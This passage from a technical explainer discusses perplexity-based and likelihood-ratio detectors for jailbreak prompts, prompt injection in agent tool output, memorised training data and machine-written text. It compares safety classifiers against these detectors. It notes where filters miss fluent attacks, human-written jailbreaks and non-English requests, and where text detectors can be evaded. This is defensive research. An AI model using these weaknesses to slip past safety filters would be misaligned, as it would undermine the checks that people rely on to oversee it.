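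*Not Safe for All* (2026), an audit of safety filters for image generators, describes a way to test for this kind of bias. The researchers pair each standard English prompt with a dialect version. They then add random typos to a copy of the standard prompt until the copy and the dialect version have the same measured similarity to the original. If a filter flags the dialect prompts more often than the misspelt ones, general unfamiliarity is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Developers could run the same test on a perplexity filter.

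### A cheap first stage

*Baseline Defenses* concludes that blocking about one in ten ordinary prompts would be "untenable", but suggests using high perplexity to trigger other defences, such as having another model paraphrase the flagged prompt, which usually removes the unreadable string. In the paper's tests, paraphrasing cut the success rate of attacks on Vicuna from 79% to 5%, the same rate as for harmful requests without a string. It also made the models' answers to ordinary instructions about 10% to 15% worse. Paraphrasing only flagged prompts would avoid this loss for most users, and wrongly flagged users would still get an answer.

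A second check can also remove most false alarms. In the base-rate example, the filter flags 10,940 prompts. Suppose a slower classifier then checks only those prompts, and it detects 90% of the hostile ones and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones. It would flag 855 hostile and about 200 harmless prompts, so 81% of the final flags would be correct. The classifier would run on 1.1% of all traffic. This assumes that the classifier is no more likely to be wrong about prompts the filter got wrong than about others, which may not hold for code or unfamiliar languages.

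The filter requires almost no extra computation when the chatbot's own model supplies the token probabilities, but a separate scoring model adds a delay. NVIDIA's checks took an average of 0.1 seconds with a graphics processor and about 2 seconds without one. NVIDIA's *Use Jailbreak Detection Heuristics* recommends them as an alternative that requires less computation than having a language model examine every prompt.

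In *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026) tested a related first stage. Their detector tracks the entropy of the model's next-token predictions and checks for a sustained rise above the level typical of the chatbot's standing instructions. Only prompts with a large enough rise go to Llama Guard, a trained safety classifier from Meta. On mostly harmless traffic, this cut Llama Guard calls by 17% to 22% while preserving detection quality.

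Plain perplexity would probably be a poor substitute for Alshaalan and Rodrigues's detector. In one test, they chose harmless prompts with perplexities similar to those of fluent attacks. With Llama 2 7B, their detector had an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.46 for perplexity.

If prompts with low perplexity skip the trained classifier, fluent attacks will skip it too. A perplexity filter is therefore safer as an extra check alongside a classifier than as the test that decides whether the classifier runs.

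### What trained classifiers add

A trained classifier learns from examples of harmful and harmless requests, so it can respond to what a prompt asks for as well as how predictable it is. *SoK* compared several classifiers with the perplexity filter on nine kinds of attack. These are the shares of prompts that each one flagged:

| Filter | Unreadable strings | Jailbreaks written by people | Harmful requests in Bengali | Average of nine kinds |
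|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 38% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Llama Guard | 61% | 44% | 5% | 30% |
| Prompt Guard | 92% | 100% | 0% | 40% |
| WildGuard | 98% | 97% | 20% | 65% |
| GuardReasoner | 100% | 99% | 65% | 72% |

The perplexity filter flagged none of the attacks in the other eight categories, and all four classifiers also did better than the filter on unreadable strings. But the filter added negligible delay and had the lowest false positive rate of the methods compared on harmless requests that sound harmful. GuardReasoner, which writes out its reasoning before deciding, had one of the longest delays.

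The Bengali results also show that training doesn't remove the language problem. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), which presents a classifier for Russian and English, notes that developers have trained and tested published safety filters mainly on English.

Trained classifiers can also flag harmless prompts because they contain words typical of attacks. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested several classifiers on such prompts. Granite wrongly flagged 1.8% of the prompts with one such word and 10.6% of those with three. ShieldGemma and LLaDA-Guard flagged none.

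Differences in format can affect false positive rates even more. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) tested detectors of hidden instructions on harmless output from software tools that AI agents use. One detector, ProtectAI v2, flagged 0.5% of ordinary web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 30% of the tool output in one benchmark and 67% in another. A detector from Horizon-Labs flagged less than 1% of the tool output in each. A low false positive rate on ordinary prose therefore doesn't show that a detector, whether trained or based on perplexity, will work on an agent's tool output.

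## Scores that compare a text against a baseline

Low perplexity can mean that a text resembles the model's training data, or only that almost any model would predict it well. To separate the two, a detector can score the same text with a baseline, such as a general language model or a file compressor, and subtract that score from the model's, which cancels out whatever lowers both scores.

### What the subtraction removes

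Write p for the model trained on normal data and b for the baseline. For texts from a source q, the average difference in surprise is

$$\big[H(q) + D(q\,\|\,p)\big] - \big[H(q) + D(q\,\|\,b)\big] \;=\; D(q\,\|\,p) - D(q\,\|\,b)$$

The comparison cancels the entropy of the source, which made the plain score misleading. The next table gives values in nats per token for the same invented tide notices and poems, using a baseline trained on the whole web.

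| Source | Entropy | Surprise of the news model | Surprise of the baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News reports | 3.0 | 3.2 | 3.6 | −0.4 |
| Tide notices | 0.8 | 2.3 | 1.3 | +1.0 |
| Experimental poetry | 3.3 | 4.8 | 3.8 | +1.0 |

A filter that flags differences above zero would now catch both foreign sources. The filter works only because the baseline predicts tide notices better than the news model does. A baseline with a divergence of 1.9 on the notices would give them a difference of −0.4, the same as the news.

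The choice of baseline therefore amounts to a guess about the foreign source. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, the best possible test compares a text's probability under the foreign source with its probability under the normal one. Nobody knows the foreign source in advance, so Zhang and colleagues, who found the extreme reversal on newsgroup posts, describe the baseline as a proxy for it. Plain likelihood is then also a ratio, with a baseline that gives every possible input the same probability. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) shows that plain likelihood is optimal if foreign data are spread uniformly. Uniformly spread text would be random strings of characters, whereas most unfamiliar text is meaningful language.

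### A background model for genomes and images

One way to build a baseline is to train a second model on damaged copies of the normal data. Ren, Liu and colleagues developed this method in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) for identifying bacteria from their DNA. A classifier can identify only the classes of bacteria in its training data, and biologists keep discovering new ones, so sequences from unknown classes need to be flagged.

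The researchers trained a model on 250-letter sequences from ten classes of bacteria discovered before 2011 and tested it on 60 classes discovered after 2016. Plain likelihood had an AUROC of only 0.626 and depended heavily on a sequence's share of the letters G and C. That share varies from 16.5% to 75% among bacteria, so an unknown bacterium can get a high likelihood just by having a favourable mix of letters.

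To correct for this, they assumed that an input x consists of a background part, such as the overall mix of letters, and a semantic part specific to the normal data. The procedure has three steps:

1. Copy the training data and replace randomly chosen letters with other letters. Replacing 10% to 20% usually worked well.
2. Train a background model of the same design on the damaged copies. It can still learn the overall mix of letters, but loses most of the specific patterns.
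3. Score each new input by the log-likelihood ratio

$$\text{LLR}(x) = \log p(x) - \log p_{\text{background}}(x)$$

A low value is a sign of foreign data. If both models predict the background equally well, its contribution cancels. Ren and colleagues also tested the method on images, using an improved version of PixelCNN. These are the AUROCs:

| Normal data | Foreign data | Likelihood | Likelihood ratio |
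|---|---|---|---|
| Bacteria discovered before 2011 | Bacteria discovered after 2016 | 0.626 | 0.755 |
| Clothing | Handwritten digits | 0.089 | 0.994 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | House numbers | 0.095 | 0.930 |

In the clothing test, the likelihood of an image mostly reflected how many of its pixels were black (a correlation of 0.85). Images of digits have large black backgrounds, which raised their likelihood, and the ratio removed almost all of this advantage. The improvement on bacteria was smaller. At a threshold that caught 80% of the sequences from new classes, the detector also flagged 47% of those from known classes, down from 66%. New classes genetically close to the known ones were the hardest to detect.

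The amount of damage needs tuning, because too little leaves the background model so similar to the main one that the semantic part cancels too, while too much stops it from capturing the background. The researchers chose the amount using other foreign data, such as bacteria discovered between 2011 and 2016, but found that simulated foreign data could also work.

They suggested that text has a similar structure, with common function words as the background. According to Zhang and colleagues, Gangal and colleagues brought the method to text in 2020, using a background model trained on random combinations of words.

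### Subtracting the compressed size

A file compressor is a baseline that needs no training. In *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) argued that image models give simple images a high likelihood regardless of their content. They tested this by averaging the pixels of random-noise images over larger and larger blocks, and the likelihood rose steadily as the images became simpler. For models trained on CIFAR-10, likelihood and compressed size had a correlation of −0.90 or stronger across a dozen sets of images.

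Their corrected score subtracts the compressed size L(x) from the model's surprise, with both in bits per colour value:

$$S(x) = -\frac{1}{d}\log_2 p(x) - L(x)$$

Here d is the number of colour values, and a higher S means a more foreign input. A compressor that stores an input in n bits implicitly gives it a probability of 2⁻ⁿ, so S is a likelihood ratio too. The table shows AUROCs for a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, with the two-sided test applied to single images instead of groups.

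| Foreign images | Likelihood | Two-sided test | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-colour images | 0.024 | 0.963 | 1.000 |
| House numbers | 0.083 | 0.845 | 0.950 |
| Celebrity faces | 0.621 | 0.458 | 0.863 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 0.582 | 0.576 | 0.736 |

The correction helped least with CIFAR-100, whose photographs are about as complex as those in CIFAR-10. With the improved PixelCNN, the AUROC for CIFAR-100 rose only from 0.526 to 0.535. Even Glow's 0.736 overstates how well the score works, because Serrà and colleagues compared images from other datasets with the training images, and the same comparison gave an AUROC of 0.618 for new CIFAR-10 photographs, which are normal.

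The result can also depend on the compressor. For a Glow model trained on clothing and tested on handwritten digits, the AUROC was 0.997 with FLIF, 0.841 with PNG, and 0.493 with JPEG2000. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) later adapted the complexity correction to diffusion models.

### Compressed size and repeated text

A similar correction for text arose from a different problem. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) looked for passages that GPT-2 had memorised. They generated a large amount of text with the model and searched it for samples with very low perplexity, a common sign of memorisation. The search also returned many repeated strings, which the model predicted well without having memorised them.

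"Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models" compared perplexity with the size of the text after compression by zlib, a common compression library. Zlib replaces a repeated passage with a short reference to the earlier copy, so it exploits the same redundancy as an induction head. A memorised paragraph has no such redundancy, so zlib compresses it poorly even though the model gives it low perplexity.

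For example, ten copies of the random 20-token string have a total surprise of 209 nats (about 301 bits), while 200 tokens of ordinary prose have 600 nats (about 866 bits). The compressed sizes below are assumptions, and so is the memorised passage's surprise of 0.1 nats per token.

| 200-token text | Surprise in bits | Compressed size in bits | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random string, ten copies | 301 | 800 | 0.38 |
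| Ordinary prose | 866 | 4,000 | 0.22 |
| Memorised prose | 29 | 4,000 | 0.007 |

The gibberish looks much more predictable than the prose when measured by raw surprise, but less predictable when surprise is divided by compressed size. Repeating the random string hardly changes this ratio, because a single copy would have a surprise of 289 bits and compress to nearly the same size as ten copies.

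The exact formula affects the ranking. *Ethicist* (2023), which uses this comparison as a rival method, divides the compressed length by perplexity instead of its logarithm, and treats high values as signs of memorisation. With the figures above, that gives 282 for the gibberish (800 divided by 2.84) and 199 for the prose, so the gibberish ranks above the prose again. The memorised passage still ranks first, at about 3,600.

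Carlini and colleagues also tried a smaller GPT-2 model as a baseline, because it should still give repeated strings low perplexity but should have memorised less. Another baseline was the same text in lower case, since a model that has memorised a passage gives a higher probability to its original capitalisation. *Privacy Implications of Retrieval-Based Language Models* (2023) similarly divides perplexity by that of a reference model, because common text can have very low perplexity without containing anything private.

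Correcting for compressed size doesn't always help much. *Bag of Tricks for Training Data Extraction from Language Models* (2023) found only a marginal improvement when choosing among several possible endings of a passage. These endings are probably about equally compressible, so there is little to correct.

In newer kinds of model, low perplexity can still indicate repetition rather than memorization. *Training-Data Extraction from Genomic Language Models* (2026) took the sequence with the lowest perplexity from each of 27 runs. None met the main criterion for a copy of training data, and 26 were too repetitive or too simple by at least one measure. Sequences that did meet the criterion had a median perplexity of 1.079, compared with 1.008 for the rest, so higher perplexity was the better sign of a real copy. A filter for repetitive sequences would have removed nearly all of the false candidates.

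### A fine-tuned model against the original

Someone who has fine-tuned a language model on normal text already has a baseline, the model from before fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues use the ratio

$$S(x) = \frac{p_{\text{pretrained}}(x)}{p_{\text{fine-tuned}}(x)}$$

Fine-tuning raises the probability of normal text, which lowers S. Foreign text gains less from fine-tuning, or loses probability, so a high S is a warning. The original model stands in for human language in general, a better guess about most foreign text than random characters. These are the AUROCs for the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2:

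| Normal text | Foreign text | Likelihood | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | Short film reviews (SST-2) | 0.008 | 1.000 |
| Newsgroup posts | Long film reviews (IMDB) | 0.755 | 1.000 |
| Requests in SNIPS | Other SNIPS requests | 0.912 | 0.993 |
| Requests in CLINC150 | Unsupported requests | 0.821 | 0.917 |
| Ordinary emails | Spam, Enron | 0.721 | 0.991 |
| Ordinary text messages | Spam | 0.960 | 0.866 |

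The perfect score on short film reviews may be partly due to their length. S compares total probabilities, so if fine-tuning lowers the loss by 0.2 nats per token, the difference is 80 nats for a 400-token post but only 4 nats for a 20-token sentence. Length can't explain the result for IMDB, because those reviews are also long.

The ratio did worse than plain likelihood on spam text messages. The original model predicts the misspellings in spam no better than the fine-tuned one, so subtracting the original model's score removes useful information. When the researchers fine-tuned the baseline on examples of spam, the AUROC rose to 1.000, but a developer rarely has examples of the abnormal text. On CLINC150, a method that also used the labels of the normal requests had an AUROC of 0.982, well above the ratio's 0.917.

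The score failed more seriously on short questions. One test used MetaMath, a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned to solve mathematics problems, with general yes-or-no questions as the foreign inputs. Scoring the questions gave an AUROC of 0.13. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the questions' brevity, but brevity alone should push the AUROC toward 0.5, not far below it. MetaMath's training may have taught it to write solutions without making mathematics questions easier to predict.

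Having the fine-tuned model answer each question and then scoring the answer improved the results, to 0.61 for MetaMath and 0.89 for a legal model on the same foreign questions. Scoring the answer conditioned on the question raised MetaMath to 0.75 but lowered the legal model to 0.13, so a developer would have to test which part of the exchange to score.

The fine-tuned model and the original can both predict repeated gibberish by copying the earlier string, so the later copies cancel and the ratio stays close to one. The detector may still flag the gibberish if normal texts have a much lower ratio. If fine-tuning lowers the loss on normal text by 0.3 nats per token, the two models' total losses differ by 60 nats on a normal 200-token review and by roughly zero on the gibberish. They differ by only 3 nats on a normal ten-token message, which is easy to confuse with no difference.

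### Comparing a text with its own rewrites

Detectors of machine-written text need a baseline that removes the effect of subject and style. Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DetectGPT*, made one from the suspect passage itself. They hypothesised that a model gives its own text a higher probability than slightly altered versions of it, whereas altering human text can raise or lower its probability. The test works as follows:

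1. Hide random two-word spans until 15% of the words are hidden.
2. Have another language model, T5, fill the gaps. Repeat this to make about 100 rewrites.
3. Compute the log-likelihood of the original and of every rewrite under the model suspected of writing the passage.
4. Subtract the average for the rewrites from the score of the original:

$$d(x) = \log p(x) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log p(\tilde{x}_i)$$

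5. Divide d by the standard deviation of the rewrites' scores, and flag the passage if the result is above a threshold.

Suppose a machine-written passage has a log-likelihood of −600, and its rewrites average −640 with a standard deviation of 16. The perturbation test divides the difference of 40 by the standard deviation, giving a score of 2.5. A human-written passage with a log-likelihood of −550, whose rewrites average −554 with the same standard deviation, scores 0.25. Plain likelihood would rank the human passage as more machine-like, but the perturbation test would rank them the other way round.

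Mitchell and colleagues tested this on text from five models with 1.5 to 20 billion parameters. The average AUROCs were:

| Text | Plain likelihood | DetectGPT |
|---|---|---|
| News | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Stories | 0.95 | 0.97 |

For news written by the largest model, GPT-NeoX, the AUROC was 0.95, compared with 0.81 for the best of the older scores, which used word ranks. A single threshold worked fairly well for news, stories and other kinds of text, as expected if the rewrites cancel the effect of genre. The AUROC also stayed above 0.8 after the researchers replaced nearly a quarter of the machine-written words.

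The test is less accurate when the scoring model isn't the one that wrote the passage, and many commercial chatbots don't let outsiders score arbitrary text. The quality of the rewrites also matters. Filling the gaps with random words worked badly, and the researchers suspect that T5's rewrites were poor for medical text and for passages with many gaps. Scoring 100 rewrites also takes about 100 times as much computation as scoring the passage alone. *Fast-DetectGPT* (2023) needs less computation because it compares each token with alternatives drawn from a model's predictions at the same position, instead of rewriting the whole passage.

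### Binoculars and the missing prompt

A detector usually sees a chatbot's answer without the prompt. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild et al., 2024) calls the resulting difficulty the capybara problem. If someone asks for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist, the answer is easy to predict from the request. Without the request, "capybara" and "astrophysicist" in the same sentence are surprising, and a perplexity detector will probably classify the text as human-written.

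Binoculars estimates how surprising a machine's words would be in the same context. It uses two similar language models that share a tokeniser. At every position, it takes one model's probabilities for the next token and computes the average surprise of the other model if the token came from those probabilities. Averaging over the N positions gives the logarithm of the cross-perplexity:

$$\log \text{X-PPL} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{v} p_1(v \mid \text{earlier tokens})\,\log p_2(v \mid \text{earlier tokens})$$

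The inner sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. The Binoculars score is the text's log-perplexity divided by this expected value. GPT-4's answer about the capybara had a log-perplexity of 2.20 nats, above the average for human text. But its Binoculars score was 0.73, which implies an expected value of about 3.0. Binoculars classed the answer as machine-written because the score was below the threshold of 0.901. DetectGPT classed the same answer as human.

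If the same model fills both roles, the denominator becomes that model's average entropy, which Mudireddy and colleagues also compare with log-perplexity. Hans and colleagues found that using one Falcon model in both roles was competitive but less accurate than using the standard pair, Falcon-7B and its instruction-tuned version.

The main benefit appeared at very low false positive rates. The table compares perplexity under a Falcon model with Binoculars on ChatGPT's writing:

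| Text | AUROC, perplexity | Detection rate, perplexity | Detection rate, Binoculars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 1.00 | 86% | 93% |
| News | 0.99 | 65% | 95% |
| Student essays | 1.00 | 78% | 98% |

The detection rates are for a false positive rate of 0.01%. The news set had 2,500 human texts, so a single false positive would be a rate of 0.04%, and meeting the 0.01% limit required zero. Zero false positives in 2,500 texts are compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.12%.

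A high AUROC doesn't guarantee good detection at such thresholds. With Llama-2-13B and the original Llama-13B as its pair of models, Binoculars detected 99.7% of the machine text in one collection but 0.3% in another, where its AUROC was 0.997.

Binoculars only partly solves the problem of memorised text. It wrongly flagged three of 11 famous texts as machine-generated, including the US Constitution (0.76) and Martin Luther King's "I have a dream" speech (0.81). The Constitution had a low baseline, but the perplexity of its actual words was lower still. The lyrics of "Blowin' in the Wind" also had low perplexity but scored 0.92 and narrowly passed. Hans and colleagues accept these errors as consistent with the score, which measures whether a similar model could have generated the text.

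The two models can also share a weakness. Binoculars missed much of ChatGPT's writing in four non-English languages, including Urdu and Bulgarian, and the researchers suggest that the Falcon models are too weak in these languages. Binoculars can also do worse on text from newer generators. It detected about 90% of the GPT-4 answers in an existing collection but only 42% of 129 answers that the researchers generated in 2024.

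Later tests of Binoculars had mixed results. It flagged almost none of the edited manuscripts that Park and colleagues tested, but it flagged most of the human-written patent claims in Banerjee's study and did worse than guessing on scientific abstracts in GPTZero's comparison. Cross-perplexity corrects for a surprising subject, but a writer who always chooses the conventional phrase can still produce text whose perplexity is low relative to that baseline.

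### Likelihood in a representation space

A detector can also try to remove the easy content before computing the likelihood, instead of subtracting it afterwards. This approach comes from work on images. An encoder, a network already trained to recognise what pictures show, turns each image into a list of numbers that leaves out much of the colour and texture. Ding and colleagues trained a diffusion model on these lists for normal images, then flagged new images whose lists had a low likelihood.

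The normal data were photographs from ImageNet, and the foreign data were four other collections. The table compares average AUROCs for likelihood with those for a simpler method, which measures how far a new image's list is from the nearest lists for normal images.

| Encoder | Likelihood | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| MAE | 0.638 | 0.666 |
| DINO | 0.872 | 0.873 |
| DINOv2 | 0.932 | 0.931 |
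| ViT, trained with labels | 0.952 | 0.925 |

The choice of encoder mattered far more than the choice of score, so the encoder now serves as the baseline. The same was true for detecting tumours in tissue images, where likelihood had an AUROC of 0.894 with an encoder trained on tissue images and 0.613 with DINO, which was trained on ordinary photographs. A diffusion model that fitted the normal lists more closely also detected foreign images better, which is often not true of models trained on pixels.

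Järve and colleagues ran a similar test with a different encoder, ResNet-18, to find out whether likelihood itself causes the failure on images or whether the cause is computing it on pixels. They also proved that likelihood is optimal when foreign data are spread uniformly. The encoder matters here because uniformity, like density, depends on the coordinates, so each choice of encoder implies a different guess about what foreign data look like.

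There is less evidence for text. The distances that detected unfamiliar documents in summarisation and translation also rely on a model's internal representations, but they use a simpler description of the normal data. Kim, Phee and Yoon got mixed results with likelihoods computed from text embeddings.
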